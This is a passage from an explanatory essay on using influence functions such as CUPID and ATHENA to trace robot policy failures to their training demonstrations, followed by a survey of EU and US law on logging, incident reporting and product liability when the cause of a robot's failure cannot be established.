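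Suppose a policy has only one weight, $\theta$, which is the distance in centimetres that an arm reaches, whatever the camera shows. Four demonstrators reached 10, 10, 10 and 18 cm for a cup that was 10 cm away. Training with the loss $(\theta-y)^2$, where $y$ is the demonstrated distance, sets $\theta$ to the average, 12, so the arm overshoots the cup by 2 cm.

For the 18 cm demonstration, the gradient is $2(12-18) = -12$ and the curvature is 2. The result is the reach itself, so its gradient is 1. The influence is therefore $-1 \times \tfrac12 \times (-12) = 6$, and removing the demonstration should change the reach by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 10.5 cm. Retraining on the other three gives 10 cm. For one of the 10 cm demonstrations, the influence is $-2$, so removing it should lengthen the reach to 12.5 cm. Retraining without it gives 12.67 cm.

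The estimates have the right sign and order but are too small, because removing one demonstration out of four is a large change. With 100 demonstrations, the same formula would be off by only 1%. This accuracy isn't guaranteed for a network with millions of weights, where engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and can only approximate the curvature.

### From one command to a whole task

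A robot's success depends on many actions and on how objects respond to them, so nobody can compute its gradient directly from the network. The method in the CUPID paper, which also forms chapter 3 of Agia's thesis, gets round this by running the policy and combining the influence on each action with the outcome of the run:

1. Run the policy $m$ times and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
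2. For every action in these runs, estimate how much more likely each step of each demonstration made it. Call this the action influence, $\Psi_a$.
3. For each demonstration $\xi$, add up the action influences, multiply by the return, and average over the runs.

With $T$ steps in each run and each demonstration, the score is

$$\hat\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big),$$

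where $s$ and $a$ are the situation and action in the demonstration, and $s'$ and $a'$ are those in the run. A demonstration scores low if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. Engineers can then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or score a batch of new ones and add the highest.

Agia and colleagues simplify the calculation of action influence by compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers and using one trained policy, although they expect that averaging over several would be more accurate. For diffusion policies, they also replaced the network's error in predicting noise, the obvious quantity to use, with the squared size of its prediction. The training examples ranked highest using the error rarely resembled the situations in the runs, and earlier research had found that the replacement agreed better with the results of retraining.

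### What happened when demonstrations were removed or added

Agia tested the method on three real tasks with a Franka robot arm, using 25 runs to compute the scores and 25 trials to test each retrained policy. He compared it with several other ways of choosing demonstrations. DemInf selects demonstrations that are varied but predictable, without running the policy. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. Other methods chose demonstrations at random, by their similarity to successful runs, or using labels hidden from the rest.

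In the TuckBox task, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin into place, and in 40 it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. The researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable and wasn't visible to the camera. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies retrained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, about as often as policies retrained on demonstrations selected with the hidden labels. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes, and DemInf wrongly rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as poor.

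In the demonstrations for the Bookshelf task, the background was accidentally correlated with the direction of the pull. The robot had to pull a book out horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Sixty demonstrations showed a lone book against a white background. Of those with a stacked book, 20 had a white background and 40 a dark one. When tested against white, the original policy often pulled horizontally and dropped the upper book, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. After CUPID removed half the demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 84%. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them, rather than to the background.

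The third task, tying a figure-of-eight knot, had 160 demonstrations of mixed quality. Choosing demonstrations with CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over two experiments. One experiment removed demonstrations, and the other started with fewer and added those CUPID recommended.

In the simulated benchmark RoboMimic, which provided 300 demonstrations per task, the benefit of removing data varied greatly between tasks. On a two-arm task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations beat the official version, with help from an extra score for demonstration quality. On the simplest task, about 15% of the data was enough. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so a low score there did not mean a demonstration was harmful.

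These retraining experiments are good evidence that the success rate depended on which demonstrations the policy learned from. But they tested groups of demonstrations, so they do not show that any one demonstration's score was right.

The TuckBox result also shows that demonstrations can cause a failure without being mistakes. Every sliding demonstration had succeeded, and sliding worked until someone changed the bin. As with the tethered humanoid, an investigator could blame either the surroundings (the new weight distribution) or the training data (the two-to-one majority of sliding demonstrations).

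### Applying the method to VLAs

CUPID used small policies to score demonstrations. Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on the demonstrations chosen this way, and it performed much better than when they used all the data. This suggests that small policies can help find bad demonstrations for a large model with little compute. They are less suited to explaining what the large model did because, as Agia and colleagues point out, the same demonstration may influence different models in different ways.

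Later methods score the data with the VLA itself. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted CUPID's approach to $\pi_0$ by improving the gradient compression and approximating the inverse curvature. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, this reduced the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to 26. The model retrained on half the demonstrations did about as well as the one trained on all of them in familiar scenes (43.36% against 43.42%) and slightly better in randomised ones (17.30% against 15.44%).

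On six real tasks, ATHENA removed a third of the data, and average success rose from 60% to 68%. With 25 trials per task, success rose from 90 to 102 out of 150 trials, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing a third at random gave 50%. The gap between 68% and 50% is more convincing, and it suggests that the scores at least distinguish useful demonstrations from those that can be removed.

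Other methods score each demonstration against a set of good demonstrations, without running the policy first. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how much each example reduces the loss on such a set. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the inverse curvature and compares gradient directions during a short training run. An example scores low if it pushes the weights in a different direction from clean demonstrations of the same task in a similar scene. After RoboDrop removed low-scoring episodes from real datasets with collection errors, average success rose from 35.0% to 67.5%.

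That is a large improvement. Comparing an example only with similar moments makes sense, since training on a good grasp and training on a good release change the weights in different directions. But RoboDrop doesn't analyze failed runs, so it can find a demonstration with a mistimed camera without showing that this demonstration caused the robot to drop a pan.

### From a success rate to one failure

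CUPID's score averages over 25 or more runs, but an investigator usually has one failure. She could apply the formula to that run alone, with a return of −1, but most actions in a failed run are good. If a robot carries a bowl across the kitchen and drops it, the demonstrations that taught it to carry bowls would receive bad scores along with the one that taught it a poor grip. If she had more runs, the successes would partly offset the bad scores that come from ordinary actions. Without those successes, she would have to decide which actions mattered before computing the scores, perhaps by rerunning the task in a simulator with some actions changed.

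The estimates may also be wrong. Koh and Liang reported that influence functions could be informative even for networks that violate the assumptions of the derivation. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) then found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such experiments and the measures used to judge the estimates, so some of the apparent fragility may come from the tests.

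*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes research by Bae and colleagues showing that practical influence calculations can track something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining. In those cases, an influence score may still be meaningful, but it doesn't estimate whether the robot would have failed without a particular demonstration.

The same paper describes another problem, which arises when a system's behaviour affects the data it later learns from. In DAgger, for example, an expert corrects the policy in the situations it reaches. Without one early demonstration, the policy would have reached other situations and received other corrections. A calculation of that demonstration's effect from the saved dataset omits this change because it keeps the recorded corrections fixed.

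### When no single example made the difference

A failure may also depend on many demonstrations together. Suppose the arm with one weight learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 80 reached 10 cm and 20 reached 18 cm. It reaches 11.6 cm, and the gripper misses the cup if it is off by more than 1 cm. Removing any one of the 20 bad demonstrations shortens the reach to about 11.54 cm, so the arm still misses, and no single demonstration passes the but-for test. The engineer has to remove nine of them before the arm reaches 10.97 cm and grips the cup. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the 20 has a responsibility of 1/9.

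Influence scores identify all 20 demonstrations, giving each the same large score. They are less accurate at predicting the effect of removing a group. The formula predicts a change of 0.064 cm for each demonstration, so removing nine should leave the reach at 11.02 cm, which is just too far. In fact, removing nine is enough. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that removing a group can change the weights a lot, which makes an estimate based on a small change less accurate. The paper's correction improved the estimates for linear models.

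In a real network, demonstrations can also interact in ways they can't in a simple average. If the data contains two copies of a useful demonstration, removing either one may make little difference, although removing both ruins the policy. CUPID ranks demonstrations one at a time and lists its neglect of these interactions as a limitation.

### The demonstration that nobody recorded

An influence function can score only the examples it is given. If a kitchen robot drops a wet glass because nobody demonstrated how to handle one, the method still ranks the demonstrations it has. The lowest-ranked ones might show someone lifting dry mugs, and removing them would probably make the robot worse at handling mugs without improving how it handles wet glasses.

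Such gaps are probably common. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, reports that most datasets are strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations and that their makers often discard failures and near-failures. A robot trained on such data may have no example of how to recover when an object starts to slip.

CUPID can estimate the value of a new demonstration before adding it to the training set, but someone has to think of the missing situation and record it first. The engineer could record a few dozen demonstrations with wet glasses, retrain, and check whether the robot still drops wet glasses. Fei and colleagues did something similar on a large scale when they added varied camera views to a VLA's training data. If the robot stops dropping wet glasses, the lack of wet-glass demonstrations was a but-for cause of the drops. It would rarely be the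 only one, since demonstrations with oily bottles or a rule to dry the glass first might also have prevented them.

### Pretraining data that the investigator can't obtain

Many robot makers start from a VLA that another company has already trained and add only their own demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that $\pi_0$ was trained on about 10,000 hours of in-house data from seven robot configurations, plus the shared collection Open X-Embodiment. The 50-task dataset that ATHENA scored lasts 9.34 hours, less than a thousandth of that. ATHENA covers only fine-tuning, and extending it to pretraining data is left to future work.

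Physical Intelligence has released the weights of $\pi_0$ for others to adapt, but the influence formula uses the gradient of every example it scores, and nobody can compute that gradient without the example itself. An investigator with only the fine-tuning data could again rank only those examples, even if the cause was in the 10,000 hours of pretraining data she can't see.

She can at least check whether fine-tuning mattered by fine-tuning the original model on several quite different sets of demonstrations. If every resulting model makes the same mistake, the cause is probably pretraining or the design of the network. The results for $\pi_0$ in CUPID suggest that she shouldn't assume this from the start. Even with pretraining, poor demonstrations in the fine-tuning data still affected the model, and removing them helped considerably.

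### A ranking that improves the policy

Agia has a good reply to worries about inaccurate scores. To choose which demonstrations to remove, an engineer only needs the helpful ones to rank above the harmful ones, so the exact scores don't matter. In RoboMimic, the rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on two of the tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. A company whose robot keeps dropping books can retrain it on the higher-ranked half of the demonstrations and count how many books it drops. The company doesn't need to know whether demonstration 37 or demonstration 52 was to blame, and that question may have no answer if they caused the failure jointly.

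Removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations might improve the robot for reasons unrelated to the accident, so an improvement doesn't show that the ranking traces that failure. The policy might get better at opening drawers and still drop books in the situation under investigation. The improvement would be convincing, though, for a company that wants fewer failures overall.

The ranking is most useful to an investigator for choosing which retraining experiment to run. The engineer with the missed bowl could score each demonstration by how much it contributed to the gripper closing when it did, and pick the 20 with the highest scores. She would then train five policies on all the data, five without those 20, and five without a random 20, each with a different seed. At 15 hours a run, that takes a little over nine days instead of 100. She would then run all fifteen policies in a simulation of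 the failed episode. If the gripper closed early in most runs of the first and third groups but hardly ever in the second, she would have good evidence that the early closing came from those 20 demonstrations.

She would still have to watch the recordings to see what they have in common, such as an operator who always squeezed the trigger too soon. She can't look up the source of the habit in the network's weights, so she has to run the experiment to find it. If the manufacturer has deleted the demonstrations, or the habit came from another company's pretraining data, she has no examples to remove and can't run the experiment.

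## What the law requires when a cause cannot be established

Khan and Olds are misleading about whether the law requires a manufacturer to keep its demonstrations or any other record. They write that the "European Union's Convention on Roboethics 2025" requires the design of every robot to provide for complete traceability of its actions. They cite a 2010 page on a WordPress blog called Enlightenment of an Anchorwoman. Searches of the web and research databases turn up no EU instrument with that name. The page is 15 years older than the supposed convention, so it may have been a forecast or an exercise.

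Several real documents resemble the supposed convention. EURON's *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) came from a research network and has no legal force. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) comes closest, since it recommends that advanced robots carry a black box that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions. But it is a resolution in which the Parliament asks for legislation, and it does not bind manufacturers. The EU has also ratified a binding treaty on AI and human rights, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. That treaty comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and is not a convention on robots.

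### Records and explanations in EU law

The binding duties come mainly from the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023.

| Duty | Applies from | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: automatic logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | A record |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of certain decisions | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice | An explanation |
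| AI Act, Article 73: reports of serious incidents | Probably the same dates as the logs | A report and an investigation |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III: software and decision data | 20 January 2027 | A record |

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor the system after it is sold. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't list which sensor readings a robot should record, and it doesn't mention weights or random seeds. A log could therefore comply and still lack the data an engineer needs for an exact replay.

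*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) claims that its decision log satisfies Article 12. In its example, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log records a collision risk of 0.70 and that the robot would have slowed if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. This entry goes further than Article 12 requires, but it seems to rely on explicit thresholds, which a learned policy that outputs only motor commands wouldn't have.

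Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system that reaches the market before its date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so some robots may never need an Article 12 log.

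Most robots count as machinery, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made these changes, also amends the Machinery Regulation. Logging duties for robots may therefore come through that regulation and not directly from Article 12. The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that a provider intends solely for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function. A network that stops a robot for pedestrians would have a safety function, but a policy for loading a dishwasher might not, even though the robot could injure someone by dropping a knife.

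Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A robot knocking down a pedestrian is not such a decision. The 2016 "Right to Explanation" that Khan and Olds mention comes from the EU's data protection law and is similarly limited to automated decisions about people that use their personal data. Neither right requires anyone to show by experiment what a network's output depended on.

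Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a provider to find the cause. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by installing new software on a robot before anyone has examined the old version. A provider that investigates properly but finds no cause has still complied.

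The Machinery Regulation is more specific about records. A machine must log interventions in its software and the versions of its safety software, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. Winfield and colleagues left the version number optional in their draft standard for an ethical black box, but the regulation would make it compulsory for safety software. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", it must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year.

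It is arguable whether a policy counts as self-evolving if its weights are fixed after training. This regulation also gives an injured person no right to the data, because the records serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* concludes that the regulation sets a minimum level of safety but falls well short of regulating robots comprehensively.

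### What a court can presume

A manufacturer could follow all these rules and still not know why its robot swerved, but a court would still have to decide the claim of someone whose wrist was broken. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive contains rules for this situation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, presumably including the robot in the Tallinn collision.

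Under the new directive, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant therefore doesn't have to identify which weight in a learned policy is wrong.

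Suppose a delivery robot that went on sale in 2027 turns sharply on a pavement and knocks down a pedestrian, Anna, who breaks her wrist. She sues the manufacturer.

1. Anna presents her medical records and a passer-by's video. She needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as camera images, the software version and earlier complaints. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a file of weights with no guide to it might not be enough.
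3. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the robot never recorded any images, there are none to disclose. But the court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the directive's preamble extends this to products that lack a legally required means of logging.
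4. Suppose the company discloses everything. If the video shows the robot veering into someone on a clear pavement, Anna can argue that this was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which again leads to a presumption of defect. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Her argument is weaker if a cyclist had just cut in front of the robot.
5. If the malfunction isn't obvious, Anna can rely on technical complexity. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure and she shows that what she can't prove is at least likely. She doesn't have to explain how the network works in order to show that proof is too difficult.
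6. Once Anna has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind. A broken wrist fits a sudden swerve.
7. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that someone kicked the robot just before it turned.

The fifth step matters most for an opaque network. Suppose engineers replay the robot's saved images and get the same sharp turn, but can't say what in the scene produced it. In simulation, the robot swerves in 6% of runs through similar scenes, and a corrected version of the software swerves in 2%. By Dawid and colleagues' formula, the chance that the uncorrected software made the difference is at least 67%, if Anna's case resembles the simulated ones. That would probably be enough if "likely" means more likely than not. But the directive doesn't give a percentage, so courts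 in different countries may set different thresholds.

A presumption lets the court award compensation without establishing the cause. Manufacturers can fairly object that they will sometimes pay for accidents their robots did not cause. The argument for the rule is that the manufacturer chose an opaque network and is best able to keep records and run tests, neither of which Anna can do. This division of the burden seems reasonable, provided that courts take the requirement of likelihood seriously and don't treat complexity alone as evidence of a defect.

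The manufacturer also escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the robot was under its control. Member states may exclude this defence. Where they keep it, a manufacturer would struggle to use it for a swerve that ordinary simulation could have revealed.

### Crash reports, recalls and the Benavides verdict

The United States has no federal counterpart to the directive's presumptions. It regulates automated vehicles through crash reporting, recalls and lawsuits brought mostly under state law.

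Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. They don't have to explain why the crash happened. The requirement covers motor vehicles on public roads, so it doesn't apply to household robots or small delivery robots on the pavement.

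A crash report must be complete even when the cause is unknown. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

Federal law also requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal operation can establish a defect. The government did not have to identify the engineering fault behind them. This standard suits learned policies because investigators can use tests and crash records to show that a type of failure recurs, even when nobody can interpret the network.

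A recall can also address how people use a system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls in its Autosteer function might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy, a software update that added warnings and checks, didn't require anyone to explain a network's output.

The Benavides case raised similar issues. After the long dispute over the missing crash data, the jury considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. The injured man and the dead woman's family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for $42.57 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

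The amount Tesla owes is still in dispute. Tesla has argued that a pretrial agreement capped the punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, in which case it has no effect. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so Tesla's next option was a federal appeals court.

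The verdict therefore shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer liable without a technical account of why its system failed to stop, but it leaves open whether a jury would do so if the only complaint were an unexplained output from a neural network. Many US states let a jury infer a defect from an accident that wouldn't ordinarily happen without one, if the evidence rules out other causes. This resembles the EU's rule on obvious malfunctions.

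In US federal court, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to keep them from its opponent. The EU's presumption for undisclosed evidence doesn't depend on intent, so a claimant like Anna could benefit from it even if the company was only disorganised.

### Whether developers can answer for behaviour they could not foresee

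Liability for a defective product doesn't settle whether the developers did anything wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning that they cause harms nobody can fairly be blamed for. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides.

One argument for blaming developers is that they control the network's design and training, so they are negligent if they fail to prevent a harm they could foresee. Developers may also deserve blame for ignoring accepted standards of training and testing. A third argument is that they should answer even for harms nobody could foresee, because they earn money and reputation from the network's successes.

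The opposing arguments are based on how networks work. So many factors affect a decision that even another skilled developer couldn't find a single point of failure. People may also use a network in ways its developers never intended. Even in ordinary use, its outputs are hard to predict, because training arrives by chance at one of very many possible solutions, and distribution shift adds to the uncertainty.

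Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that nobody can sort a network's outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, so developers would be responsible for all of them or for none. But they deny that networks have created a new responsibility gap, because they think the same is true of people. Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, had pointed out that adults often can't give adequate reasons for their decisions and that we demand answers from them anyway. Søgaard and Stamatiou go further and call people more opaque than networks, since anyone can print out a network's calculations.

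The all-or-nothing conclusion depends on a demanding definition of foreseeability. Søgaard and Stamatiou count an event as foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability under the current conditions. Most accidents would fail that test, including most of those caused by careless drivers. Negligence usually depends on whether a reasonable person would have guarded against a *kind* of harm. A developer can predict that some images will make a delivery robot swerve and that pedestrians will be nearby, even without knowing which images. The NTSB reasoned this way about Uber's classification errors in Tempe.

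*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), which Søgaard and Stamatiou also discuss, shows the limits of this kind of foresight. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a parcel that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion toppled scales, which injured a woman further along the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway was not liable to her for the guards' conduct, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to her. A pavement robot that runs into a pedestrian is a much easier case, because pedestrians are the people such a robot endangers.

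Developers still have a good defence in some cases. Every large network makes mistakes, so knowing this in general can't be enough to make someone negligent. If a company tested its robot widely, met the accepted standards and limited its speed near people, it may have done nothing wrong when the robot swerves at an unfamiliar shadow. Strict liability, which Søgaard and Stamatiou set aside, is the obvious answer to such a case because it doesn't depend on fault. Under it, Anna can receive compensation from the manufacturer even if no developer deserves blame.

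If she did want to show that the developers were careless, she would need to know what their tests had revealed, which earlier incidents they had heard about and how they had responded. She could learn this from the company's files even if nobody could interpret the network's weights, and even a full understanding of the weights wouldn't make up for missing files.
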